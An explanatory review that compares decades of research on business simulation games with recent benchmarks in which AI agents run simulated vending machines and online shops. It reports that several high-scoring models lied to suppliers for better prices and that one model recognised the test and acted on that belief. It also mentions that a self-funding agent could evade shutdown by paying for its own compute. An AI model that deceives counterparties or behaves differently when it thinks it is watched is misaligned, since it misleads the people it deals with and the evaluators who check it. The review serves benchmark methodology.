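# What Business Simulation Games Show About Testing AI Agents That Run Companies

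## Business games and what it means to measure managerial competence

In a business game, players run simulated companies over several decision rounds while a computer model works out the results. Business schools have used such games since 1957, and in many courses the money a student's company makes counts towards the grade. Researchers have argued for almost as long about whether that money measures managerial competence, the ability to make decisions that leave a company better off. The argument now matters to AI developers too, because they test language models by having them run simulated shops and companies and scoring them on the money they end up with.

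The broadest kind of business game is the total enterprise simulation, in which the player makes the whole company's pricing, production, marketing and finance decisions. *Developments in Business Gaming A Review of the Past 40 Years* (Faria, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2009) calls these top management games. It distinguishes them from functional games, which cover a single department such as production, and concept simulations, which cover a narrower area such as advertising.

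### One decision round

The American Management Association (AMA) introduced the first widely known game of this kind, the Top Management Decision Simulation, in 1956. *Computer history and the movement of business simulations*, a 2011 conference paper by Wiemer, describes how it ran. Five teams of three to five executives each managed a company that made one product. In each round, which represented a quarter of a year, a team set its price, production rate, and spending on marketing and development, and decided whether to buy market research and whether to change its plant capacity. An administrator collected the decisions, punched them onto cards and fed them to an IBM 650 computer, which calculated each company's new position. A session usually covered twenty to forty quarters.

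Later games involve many more decisions but keep the same cycle. Players never see the demand formula, which determines how much each company sells. *An Analysis of the Interaction of Firm Demand and Industry Demand* (Goosen, 2007) works through a version small enough to follow by hand. Four companies, A, B, C and D, make up an industry, the business gaming term for the companies that compete in one simulated market. All four charge $8 until Company D cuts its price to $4.

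The formula first gives each company a weight of (11 − price) ÷ 0.05. Company D, at $4, has a weight of 140, and each of its three rivals, at $8, has a weight of 60. Company D's market share is its weight divided by the sum of all four, 140 ÷ 320, or 43.75 percent. Each rival gets 18.75 percent. The formula then sets the size of the whole market from the average price. That price has dropped from $8 to $7, so the market grows from 400 units to 4 × (13 − 7) ÷ 0.05 = 480. Company D therefore sells 210 units, up from 100, and each rival sells 90.

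Goosen's calculation stops at units sold, but a full game also works out each company's accounts. To illustrate with invented costs, suppose every company starts the round with $1,000 in cash and no inventory, pays $2 to make each unit, and pays $100 in overheads. Company D expects a surge in demand and makes 240 units, while its rivals make 100 each, as before.

| | Any company, if all had stayed at $8 | Company D at $4 | Each rival at $8 |
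|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 100 | 210 | 90 |
| Revenue | $800 | $840 | $720 |
| Cost of units sold | $200 | $420 | $180 |
| Overheads | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Profit | $500 | $320 | $440 |
| Closing cash | $1,500 | $1,260 | $1,420 |
| Unsold stock | none | 30 units | 10 units |

Company D has more than doubled its sales but earned $180 less than it would have by doing nothing. Its rivals have each lost $60 without changing any decisions. The next round starts from these closing figures, so Company D begins with $1,260 and 30 units in the warehouse, against rivals who have more cash and now know its price. If they match it at $4, the formula gives every company 180 units and a profit of $260, about half of what each earned before the cut. In *Business Games*, an early survey of the field from the State University of Iowa, Acer (1960) warned that one or two companies could bankrupt a whole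 industry with this sort of price cutting.

Working games use more complex formulas. *Simulating Market and Firm Level Demand* (Gold and Pray, 1983) proposes one in which a company's weight depends on its price, marketing spending and research spending. These terms are multiplied together, so extra advertising does less for an overpriced product. A company's share is still its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The model also takes earlier rounds into account. The designer might give this round's marketing spending a weight of 0.75 and spread the other 0.25 over earlier rounds, so a company that stops advertising keeps some of the benefit for a while. If a company attracts an implausibly large share of the orders and cannot fill them, the surplus orders go to its rivals in the same round.

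Much else carries over from round to round. In *A Random-Strategy Criterion for Validity of Simulation Game Participation*, Dickinson and Faria (1994) list the balance sheet, inventory, the delayed effects of earlier spending and sales force morale for LAPTOP, a marketing game about a computer manufacturer in which 32 decisions affect demand. Acer mentions games in which a player must order new plant capacity a year before using it. A player who overbuilds in round two may still be paying for it in round six, so a run, one complete play of a simulation from start to end, does not divide well into separate decisions.

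### From war games to the business school

Mary Birshstein, who taught at an engineering and economics institute in Leningrad, built the earliest known business game in 1932. She had the idea of adapting war games to business, and her first exercise simulated a typewriter factory's assembly line so that managers could practise handling production problems. By 1940 her team had made more than 40 others, according to Faria and colleagues, before the war interrupted the work. American business games began in 1955, when the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, made Monopologs. Its players managed inventory for a simulated Air Force supply system.

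Acer called business games an outgrowth of war games, and the designers' careers support this view. Richard Bellman, who helped design the AMA game, worked for RAND, and the design team visited the Naval War College to learn how military games worked. George Andlinger, who co-wrote a competing game for the consultancy McKinsey, had worked on army war games. Wiemer considers this account too linear and gives more credit to the arrival of commercial computers.

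That is probably half right. The AMA's own 1957 report, which Wiemer quotes, presented the game as a business "war game", so the designers were not hiding where they got the idea. They also did not strictly need a computer. Kalman Cohen and Eric Rhenman, who wrote about the game in 1961, estimated that people with desk calculators could work out a quarter's results in about 45 minutes. Wiemer argues more convincingly that players took the results as objective because they came from a computer, even though the mathematical model was simple and the players did not know its details.

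The first known use of a business game in a university was in a business policy course at the University of Washington in 1957. By 1961 the United States had more than 100 business games, and over 30,000 executives had played one. *The Use of Decision Simulations in Management Training Programs* (Faria and Schumacher, 1984) reports that a 1962 survey found games in use at 71 percent of responding business schools, and that the figure was 94 percent by 1967.

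These figures count a school as a user if anyone there runs a game. Individual teachers are another matter. Faria and Wellington (2024), in *The Experiential Learnings of Two Career Academics*, bring together the surveys that Faria and various co-authors carried out over four decades:

| Survey published | Teachers who answered | Response rate | Current users of a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 271 | 54.2% | 17.3% |
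| 1996 | 372 | 53.8% | 27.7% |
| 2004 | 1,085 | about 7.5% | 30.4% |
| 2014 | 1,024 | 3.4% | 37.6% |

Faria and Wellington read the last column as steady growth, but the response rates in the third column make that hard to accept for the later years. The rate fell from more than half in 1996 to about one in thirty in 2014, and teachers who use games are presumably keener to answer questions about them. The rise between the first two surveys is more reliable because their response rates were nearly the same. It seems safe to say that almost every established American business school was running a game somewhere by the 1990s (97.5 percent of the deans who answered in 1996 reported this), while most teachers did not use one.

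Of 29 marketing games in a 1962 listing, firms had built 20 for their own training, and in the 1960s Boeing ran three different games for three levels of management. By 1984 corporate use had declined, and Faria and Schumacher were asking why. They wrote that some executives found the games childish and some top managers feared that a poor result would hurt their standing. They also blamed the difficulty of evaluating performance, complaining that developers took great care over the simulation but gave little thought to how anyone should judge the play.

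### Teaching, research and assessment

People use business games to teach, do research and assess players, and they often cite evidence for one use to support claims about another.

Most of the evidence concerns teaching. *The Changing Nature of Simulation Research* (Faria, 2000) surveys earlier reviews and twenty-five years of conference papers from the Association for Business Simulation and Experiential Learning, the main American society for business gaming. The largest review it covers, by Joseph Wolfe in 1985, included 39 studies that compared games with other teaching methods. Games did better in 19 studies, traditional methods did better in 10, and 10 showed no difference. Such studies usually compare the methods using a final exam that all the classes take.

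Even if all of this is right, it shows only that classes that play a game tend to do at least as well on the exam as classes that do not. It does not show whether the student whose company finished first is a better manager than the student whose company finished last. The exam results could be the same if luck alone decided the ranking in the game, and a student who bankrupts a company in round four may learn more from it than the winner does. In one experiment that Faria describes, William Wellington and colleagues gave 68 students a questionnaire after every round of a marketing game. The students came to understand the simulated market correctly but did not always make correct decisions based on that understanding.

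Researchers use games as laboratories. Acer describes psychologists who used them to watch small groups under controlled conditions, and a RAND simulation that compared two ways of supplying the same Air Force units. These researchers compare groups, and with enough groups much of the luck averages out. Faria reported in 1986, from a study of more than 300 students, that teams of three did better than larger teams. That can be true even if we can learn very little about any one team from its result.

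A score has to meet a higher standard when it is used for assessment, because the assessor draws a conclusion about one particular player. Acer's 1960 list of uses for games has four headings (developing skills, conducting research, emphasising planning, stimulating thought) and does not include picking out good managers. Games came to be used for assessment anyway. In the course that Dickinson and Faria studied, 660 students played LAPTOP in companies of four, and the company's earnings decided 20 percent of each student's grade. Faria and Schumacher recommended that firms use games to screen employees who were about to move up into management, reasoning that a game lets an observer see analytical and decision-making skills at work. That is plausible, but they offered no evidence that people who play well go on to manage well, which the recommendation depends on.

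### Fidelity, reliability and two kinds of validity

Whether a score can bear that weight depends on several properties of the game, and it pays to keep them apart.

Fidelity is how closely the simulation resembles the business world it represents. Goosen's market loses fidelity if the designer changes the 13 in the formula to a 10, because Company D's price cut then raises each rival's sales from 40 units to 45.

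Reliability is how consistently a player gets the same relative score when tested again. A game is reliable if the students who come first, second and third in an industry finish in much the same order when they play again against new opponents.

A score has construct validity if it reflects the ability it is meant to measure and not something else. The $60 that each of Company D's rivals lost is a small failure of construct validity, because it lowered their scores but had nothing to do with their competence.

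A score has predictive validity if it forecasts later success outside the game. For example, if the students who ran the most profitable companies in the game earn higher salaries five years after graduation, the score has predictive validity for salary. Salary is then the criterion, the outside measure against which researchers check the score.

In standard test theory, the correlation between a score and any criterion cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so scores from a game with a reliability of 0.25 cannot correlate above 0.5 with salary or anything else. This limit applies even to a faithful simulation, which would produce unreliable scores if luck decided who prospered in the market it simulated. A crude game, on the other hand, might predict careers reasonably well if it rewarded arithmetic and persistence and employers did too.

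The older literature blurs this distinction by using "external validity" for both things. Dickinson and Faria write that researchers have generally taken the term to mean how well a model matches its real-world counterpart. In the same paragraph, they say researchers have tested it by comparing executives' results in a game with their results at work, or students' results with their later careers. Neither comparison examines the model. Wolfe and Roberts (1983), in *A Longitudinal Study of the External Validity of a Business Management Game*, use the term only for prediction, in a five-year follow-up of former students. A reader told that a game is "externally valid" therefore has to find out whether somebody compared its market with a real one or tracked its former players. Feinstein and Cannon (2001), in *Fidelity, Verifiability, and Validity of Simulation*, note that after almost 40 years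 of research the field still had no accepted method for evaluating simulations, which several reviewers had attributed to badly designed studies, the lack of a shared classification and poorly defined concepts. Using "fidelity" for a model's likeness to the real world and "predictive validity" for how well game results predict performance outside the game avoids the confusion.

### Why anyone would put an AI agent in charge of a simulated company

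A simulated-firm benchmark is a standard test that scores an AI agent on the results of running a simulated business, such as the vending machine in Vending-Bench. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. It might write to a supplier, change a price, then look up the bank balance. These tests are meant to measure economic autonomy, the ability of an AI agent to earn and manage money over time without people making its decisions. A firm considering handing a shop or a budget to an agent wants to know how long it can safely leave the agent unsupervised. People who worry about losing control of AI systems care about this ability because an agent that could support itself could also pay for its own computing power, so cutting off its funds would no longer stop it. Both concerns involve long-horizon work, which takes hundreds or thousands of dependent steps,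 so early decisions shape later ones. An exam of separate questions cannot show whether an agent that orders sensibly on day 3 will still remember the order and the bill on day 200.

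## Tests in which AI agents run simulated businesses

The current line of simulated-firm benchmarks began with *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave a language model $500 and a simulated vending machine to stock, and let it trade for up to 2,000 messages. By early 2025, models could beat most professional programmers in coding contests, but they were not doing ordinary remote office work. Backlund and Petersson, who work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, suspected that models lost track of what they were doing over long stretches of work. They therefore chose a business made up of easy steps, so that the only difficulty was the length of the task.

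### The original vending machine

The agent finds wholesalers with a search engine and emails them. A second language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and goods arrive a few days after an order. A sub-agent, standing in for a worker on site, fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash on the main agent's instructions. Each tool use moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent cannot pay for ten days in a row. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of a word), so it has a scratchpad and two databases for notes.

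The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which includes its cash, the cash still in the machine and unsold stock at its wholesale price. Nine models ran five times each. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93, though it sold nothing in one run, and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $906.86. The other seven averaged between $274 and $594, and four of them finished with less than they started with.

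Much of Sonnet's $2,217.93 net worth was unsold stock. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more than $500 in cash. In the run with the highest net worth, Sonnet kept ordering new products when the machine ran low instead of using the ones it already had in storage. The scoring rule counted the growing stock at full wholesale value, whether or not it would sell.

### A year in Vending-Bench 2

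The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a full simulated year and counts only the money in the bank.

The instructions give the agent a name, Charles Paxton, an email address, a storage space and an outdoor vending machine in San Francisco. According to them, only its bank balance after one year counts. The agent again starts with $500 and pays $2 a day. It searches for suppliers, writes to them and bargains. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after agreeing to them, and even honest ones try to get as much as they can. Deliveries can be late, and a supplier the agent has relied on for months can go out of business.

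Once the goods reach storage, the agent moves them to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Card payments reach the bank within a day, but the agent has to collect the coins. Unhappy customers write to demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens. Andon Labs averages the final balance over five runs.

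The fee adds up to $730 over the year, more than the opening balance. An agent that did nothing would run out of money on day 250 and go bankrupt less than two weeks later, which gives the benchmark a natural baseline.

### Scores since late 2025

Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the first rankings in late 2025. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 held the record with $11,182. That result comes from the version in which each agent trades alone, although TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) described it as a year of competitive trading. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised the record to $15,515 in September. The newest standings, from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in mid-November with $16,484. The table shows a selection of models.

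| Model | Developer | Mean final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | $7,524 |

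Small differences in this table mean little. For example, Andon Labs reports a margin of error of plus or minus $1,074 for GPT-6 Astra, which is larger than the gap between that model and first place.

Results have risen overall. Andon Labs fits a straight line through the models that set a record when they appeared, and the line climbs by $822 a month. The fit is close (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but a close fit is easier to get with a series of records because it can never fall. On the same chart, Chinese models trail Western ones by about 111 days but have been improving by $1,047 a month.

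Progress is less regular within a single developer's models. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok went from $35 with version 4.3, barely better than doing nothing, to $10,537 with version 4.7. But Claude Opus 5.5 made about $1,950 less than Claude Opus 5. Several high scorers, including Opus 5.5, also lied to suppliers to get better prices.

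The same post gives the cost of using each model for one simulated year: $810 for GPT-6 Astra, $476 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. The simulated business does not pay this cost, which is a significant omission for a test of economic autonomy. If the business paid it, Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol would shrink from $1,087 to $381.

Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November. According to Andon Labs' account, which 新智元 summarises, the agent recognised the test and recalled the published paper about it. It correctly wrote that every product has a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price), a reference price and a base level of sales, the three values that Backlund and Petersson describe. The agent then treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as part of the test. It placed only small orders, which ruled out wholesale discounts, and paid about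 40 percent more than it needed to for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution, and also mentions weak bargaining and poor recall. Still, Fable 5.2's $9,628 partly reflects its beliefs about how it was being tested, a problem for construct validity that the 1957 business games did not have.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents operate machines at the same location. This brings back the feature of a business-game industry that the solo test lacks, since one agent's price cut now takes customers from the others. Three models played four games against one another in September 2026:

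| Model | Alone | In the arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. Grok's $1,302 lead over Opus disappeared, but four games are too few to tell whether Opus handles competition better.

### Online shops, a supermarket and a startup

Other groups have simulated larger businesses. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, has the most detailed results. It gave each of 18 models ¥100,000 and a simulated year to run up to four online shops. The agents chose from 6,886 products based on real listings and bargained with 576 suppliers, about a quarter of whom were frauds.

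The agent's working day in this simulation is limited to 600 minutes. Checking the bank balance takes 10 minutes, opening a shop takes 60, and sending a message takes 30, whether it goes to one supplier or ten. When a shop ships an order, the payment stays in escrow for nine days and then moves to a wallet on the shopping platform, from which the agent must withdraw it. Meanwhile, rent and storage fees come out of the bank account every morning, and the agent goes bankrupt if the account is overdrawn ten mornings in a row. The score is the total in the bank, the wallet and escrow at the end of the year, so unsold stock does not add to it.

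Every model played the year five times. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged ¥1,431,425, about 14 times the money it started with. Anthropic's Fable 5 came second with ¥805,000 and GPT-5.5 third with ¥702,000. Three models ended with less than they started with, and the weakest, Qwen3.5-Plus, averaged ¥1,100 and went bankrupt in four of its five runs.

Fan and colleagues designed the market to follow fixed rules, and they argue that any difference in outcome must therefore come from the agent's policy and not from chance. The market adds no randomness, but the models' output still varies from run to run. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max played the same year five times and finished with between ¥6,290 and ¥358,790. The Qwen Team's own Qwen3.8-Max-Preview came first among the ten open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download). The team has published its code, so others can check the results.

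The team also scored six skills, and the richest agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not the best at most of them. It sent 18.5 percent of its purchasing budget to fraudulent suppliers, the third-highest share of the 18 models. Claude Opus 4.7 sent 0.12 percent and bargained best, but averaged only ¥259,000. An agent can survive fraud in this market because a fraudulent supplier usually delivers most of the goods or charges a price that an honest one might also have charged. A company that chose agents by final assets alone would not learn that the top earner was easy to cheat.

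Five models appear both here and in Andon Labs' September top ten, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Model | Vending-Bench 2 | E-Commerce Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ¥259,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ¥1,431,000 |
| GLM 5.2 | $8,314 | ¥301,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | ¥258,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | ¥702,000 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero, on a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). It rises to 0.1 if GLM 5.2 is ranked by its run at a higher effort setting, which made only ¥115,000. A wider sample would probably show more agreement, because these five models are a small and unusually similar group from the top of one ranking. But if both tests measured a general ability to run a business, it would be odd for GPT-5.6 Sol to make less than Opus 4.7 with a vending machine and more than five times as much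 with online shops.

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) also simulates a year of online selling, with 26 tools and 98,843 real product records. It tests how agents handle feedback that arrives at different speeds. An agent learns of a supplier's problems promptly, but refunds, bad reviews and penalties arrive long after the decisions that caused them, so it has to trace individual orders back to those decisions and revise them. The team tested eight models in two agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its history and carries out its tool calls. There were 48 runs across the 16 configurations, or three each if the runs were divided evenly. The best configuration ended with 27.3 percent of the human participants' average final net assets.

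Two more benchmarks leave out supplier bargaining. RetailBench, by Linghua Zhang and colleagues, simulates 180 days in a supermarket, and YC-Bench, by Muyu He and colleagues, simulates a year at a startup whose clients follow fixed rules. CEO-Bench and CoffeeBench also date from 2026, and CoffeeBench puts different kinds of agents into one economy. The next table draws mainly on a comparison by Fan and colleagues.

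| Benchmark | Business | Length of a run | Agent actions per run | Supplier bargaining | Parties that cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | One vending machine | Until 2,000 messages | Up to 2,000 | Yes | No |
| Vending-Bench 2 | One vending machine | 1 year | 3,000–6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| YC-Bench | Startup | 1 year | About 500 | No | Yes |
| MerchantBench | Online shop | 1 year | About 700 | No | No |
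| RetailBench | Supermarket | 180 days | About 1,000 | No | No |
| E-Commerce Bench | Up to four online shops | 1 year | 1,000–4,000 | Yes | Yes |

A simulated year can involve 500 actions or 6,000. An agent makes one to two moves a day on average in YC-Bench and eight to sixteen in Vending-Bench 2, so the amount of simulated time is a poor guide to how long-horizon a test is.

### How the runs go wrong

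The best-known failure, from February 2025, occurred in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived and told the sub-agent to stock the goods. When this produced errors, it searched for a support team that did not exist. It also wrongly assumed that ten days without sales would end the run, when the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It emailed imaginary executives about a critical business failure, announced that the business was closing, and then tried to contact the FBI because its account was still being charged the $2 fee.

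Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when such breakdowns happened and when the agent's 30,000-token window filled up, and suggested that memory limits did not cause them. The evidence for this is thin because the window stays full for the rest of the run, so a model could forget something important and break down at any later point.

Averages above $14,000 suggest that such collapses have become rarer in the strongest models, but agents still made mistakes about things in transit in 2026. In E-Commerce Bench, where the thing in transit is money, ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. GPT-5.5 failed twice on day 17, so its account must have been overdrawn by day 8, before any shop could have received a payment. In other runs, agents had money available but had not withdrawn it. Across all runs, agents had a negative bank balance on 177 mornings, and on 66 of those the platform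 wallet held enough to cover the shortfall. A withdrawal takes ten simulated minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each went bankrupt in two of five runs, while newer models from the same developers (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol) never did.

The start of gradual inactivity is harder to date because the early evidence mixes agents doing less with runs ending. In the 2025 test, average tool use fell for all models, most noticeably after about day 120. Backlund and Petersson attribute most of the decline for the top two models to runs ending, which lowers the average even if the remaining agents are as active as before. But o3-mini did become inactive, spending long periods only waiting for the next day, without restocking or writing to suppliers. Its net worth fell around day 150 as the fees continued.

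In 2026, Shi and colleagues still saw agents gradually stop acting or narrow their work to a small routine. E-Commerce Bench gives an idea of what such a routine looks like. Shipping orders, moving to the next day, withdrawing money and listing stock made up 71.8 percent of all tool calls, while changing prices made up 0.66 percent. Half of the 18 models revised their prices fewer than three times a year on average, even though promotions and seasons shifted demand.

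The leading models no longer seem to shut down completely. Andon Labs says that the top models in Vending-Bench 2 keep using tools at a steady rate through the whole year. Fan and colleagues looked for a collapse late in the year and found only a partial one, in which growth slowed after the first quarter and then levelled off.

Memory problems have persisted longest. In a 2025 test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every day but never read one back. Agents in E-Commerce Bench could keep up to 20 notes, which remained after the software deleted old messages to make room, but only 2.1 percent of the agents' calls involved these notes. About a third of their catalogue and supplier searches repeated earlier ones from the same run.

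Using memory more can also do harm. Shi and colleagues report that some agents reinforced incorrect assumptions through their own notes. For example, an agent might note in March that a supplier is reliable. By June the software has deleted the March messages, including the ones about a short delivery, but the note remains. The agent reads it before each order and takes every new order as further confirmation. Poor recall was still one of Fable 5.2's weaknesses in November 2026.

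Perhaps the most serious finding is that agents mostly fail to improve with experience. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 cases in which an agent rebought an item from the same honest supplier. They measured how far each new price exceeded the lowest the agent had already obtained, and compared the result with a random shuffling of the agent's own prices. A score of 1 is equivalent to random order. An agent scores above 1 if it pays ¥8, then ¥9, then ¥10, and below 1 if it pays those prices in reverse order. The median score was 1.369, and only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview (0.834) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.918) scored below 1.

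Agents also kept dealing with fraudulent suppliers. Of 1,141 deals with these suppliers, 943 involved a supplier and item that the agent had dealt with at least twice, and for 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers took a larger share of deals late in the year than early on. This is partly because the agent gets no message identifying which supplier sent a bad batch, so it has to investigate. Fan and colleagues could not separate the other possible causes: the software deletes the record of old prices, agents seldom make notes of them, and the model is not retrained during the year.

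These results are for models from mid-2026 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon may do better, but their Vending-Bench 2 scores are not enough to establish whether they do, because a final balance does not show whether an agent bargained better in December than in January.

### What the human comparisons can show

The human result in the original Vending-Bench comes from one person who played once. The participant had no prior knowledge of the task, used a chat interface with the same instructions and tools as the models, and stopped after five hours. By then 67 simulated days had passed and the business was worth $844.05.

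This puts the person third, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, but the players traded for different lengths of time. The person gained $344 in 67 days, or about $5.10 a day. The average o3-mini run gained $407 and kept selling until day 86, which is about $4.70 a day. Sonnet was well ahead at about $17 a day, although the person did about as well on cash alone. Backlund and Petersson add that human results probably vary much less than models' results. That may be true, but a single human run can't show how much human results vary. The comparison does show that a newcomer could make a steady profit in a market where most models of early 2025 could not.

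No human played Vending-Bench 2. Andon Labs instead calculated that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, based on a profit of $206 a day over 302 days ($62,212) plus the opening $500. The research group Epoch AI, which republishes the leaderboard, cites this estimate and concludes that top models reach only a small fraction of skilled human performance. Gemini 4 Carbon's balance is 26 percent of the estimate.

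The figure suggests that agents can still score higher on the test. It is a much weaker guide to how well a person would do, because Andon Labs built the market and knows how it works, while a player would have to learn this during the game and lose money on mistakes. A skilled person might make $63,000 or $15,000. Testing this would take about 27 hours per simulated year at the pace of the 2025 participant.

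RetailBench compares the agent with an oracle, a policy that has access to information the agent does not get. This avoids guesswork about human skill and gives a fixed standard that other researchers can reproduce. Scoring below the oracle does not necessarily mean the agent performed badly, because a good human manager would also score below it.

MerchantBench is the only one of these tests that compares agents with a group of people who actually played, so its 27.3 percent figure is the best available evidence that agents still trailed humans at running a simulated business in mid-2026. Shi and colleagues also compared the best of 16 configurations with the average person, which favours the agents. If the players began with some capital, the gap in profit was wider than the gap in net assets, because the opening capital counts towards both sides of the ratio.

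Averages can also exaggerate a gap, particularly in a business where players can reinvest profits and earn far more in one good year than in the others. Suppose four of five human players finish with $100,000 and the fifth with $1,000,000. The human average is $280,000, so an agent that finishes with $100,000 reaches only 36 percent of it, despite doing as well as most of the people. The median human result, or the share of people the agent beat, would better show how it compares with a typical player. The comparison also depends on whether the players were experienced merchants or beginners, and whether they were allowed a practice year.

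## Checks of the simulated market against real business

Comparing agents with people shows which do better in a simulated market, but not whether that market behaves like a real one. Researchers have to test that separately, and they have rarely done so. *A Universal Mathematical Law Criterion for Algorithmic Validity* (Dickinson, 2002) reviewed the business-game literature and listed twenty papers that proposed formulas for demand, costs, product quality and the like, but only three that compared simulated companies with real ones.

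### Fidelity, verification and validation

Feinstein and Cannon distinguish fidelity from verification and validation, which people tend to confuse with it when they call a game realistic. Verification checks whether the program does what its designer meant it to do, and validation checks whether the simulation supports the conclusion someone wants to draw from it.

Goosen's four-company market illustrates the difference between verification and validation. If Company D raises its price to $12 while its rivals stay at $8, its weight becomes (11 − 12) ÷ 0.05 = −20, which gives it a market share of −12.5 percent and sales of −40 units. No designer intends negative sales, so this is a failure of verification. A line of code that sets the weight to zero for prices above $11 would fix it. The program still might not match how real customers react to prices, which is a matter for validation.

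In 1982, Pray and Gold found that the demand functions of four published business games became illogical and unstable outside certain ranges, according to Wolfe and Jackson's *An Investigation of the Need for Valid Business Game Algorithms* (1989). Students who set sensible prices might never go outside those ranges, but an AI agent that makes thousands of moves, some of them strange, is more likely to.

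What counts as validation also depends on the game's purpose. Feinstein and Cannon use "representational validity" for a model that behaves like the thing it models, and "educational validity" for a game that works for teaching or assessing people. For assessment, they would want evidence that players need real business skills to do well. A game can have either kind of validity without the other. A faithful market might be so complicated that nobody can see how it works, and a game could teach the wrong lessons very effectively.

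Players cannot be relied on to notice a bad model. Wolfe and Jackson planted a fault in the Business Management Laboratory, a fairly complex game, so that advertising did almost nothing for each company's main product in its first sales area. In a trial run, the fault lowered demand for that product in that area by 34.7 percent. They assigned 100 students to three-person companies in five industries, and three of the industries had the fault. Afterwards the students rated the realism of ten features of the game. The ratings for advertising did not differ significantly between students who had played the faulty version and those who had played the normal one.

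Wolfe and Jackson also concluded that the fault had no discernible effect on the companies' results, but their test does not show this. They checked whether teams that noticed the fault earned more than teams that did not. That comparison would not detect a fault that hurt every company in an industry equally.

### When more detail makes a game worse

Cannon (1995), in *Dealing with the Complexity Paradox in Business Simulation Games*, treats this experiment as a symptom of a wider problem. A designer who wants realism adds more decisions and models more parts of the business. Each addition gives players another possible explanation for a good or bad quarter. Past some point, they can no longer connect what they did with what happened, so the added realism stops them from learning or leads them to learn superstitions such as "we drive tough bargains".

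Cannon thinks real organisations face the same difficulty and deal with it by dividing up the work. A purchasing manager, for example, is responsible for the quality of supply contracts rather than the whole firm's profit, so it is easier to see how effort affects results. Cannon suggests building games in the same way, with staged decisions, specialised teams and intermediate measures of performance.

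Experiments have given mixed results on whether more complex games teach more. In 1978 Joseph Wolfe compared three games of widely differing complexity, and the most complex one had the best results in all three learning categories he examined. It also lost the most students. If the weaker students left, the average of those who remained would have risen even if the game taught them nothing extra. A tightly controlled study by Raia in 1966 found that a more complex version of a game added nothing to students' knowledge of business policy. Wolfe's games covered a much wider range of complexity than Raia's two versions, which may explain the disagreement.

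Both experiments measured learning, but when a game serves as a test, an obscure link between cause and effect can be a legitimate part of the test if a careful player could uncover it, and a flaw otherwise. In E-Commerce Bench, the simulation pools all the stock of one item, so an agent that buys the item from both an honest supplier and a fraudulent one cannot tell from the return rate which of them sent the defective goods. The agent could still find out by buying from one supplier at a time, so this is a fair test of investigation. If the simulation mixed in other suppliers' goods whatever the agent did, failure to find the culprit would be weak evidence about the agent's ability.

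### Comparing games with company records

The most direct check is whether simulated companies show the same patterns as real ones. *Relationships Between R&D and Profitability* (House, Parks and Lindstrom, 1994) did this for research spending. It compared 26 computer hardware companies and 24 pharmaceutical companies with 29 companies from the Business Strategy Game and 28 from the Multinational Management Game. The table gives the correlations between first-year research spending and return on sales (profit as a share of revenue).

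| | Research ÷ sales, same year | Research ÷ sales, next year | Research per employee, same year | Research per employee, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 0.28 | −0.13 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Business Strategy Game | −0.17 | −0.54 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Multinational Management Game | −0.38 | −0.36 | −0.46 | −0.45 |

The researchers also calculated correlations with return on assets, giving 16 comparisons between each game and the two real industries. The correlations had the same sign in nine of the comparisons for the Business Strategy Game and in one for the Multinational Management Game. The correlations for the two industries had the same sign in seven of eight cases, so there was a pattern for the games to match.

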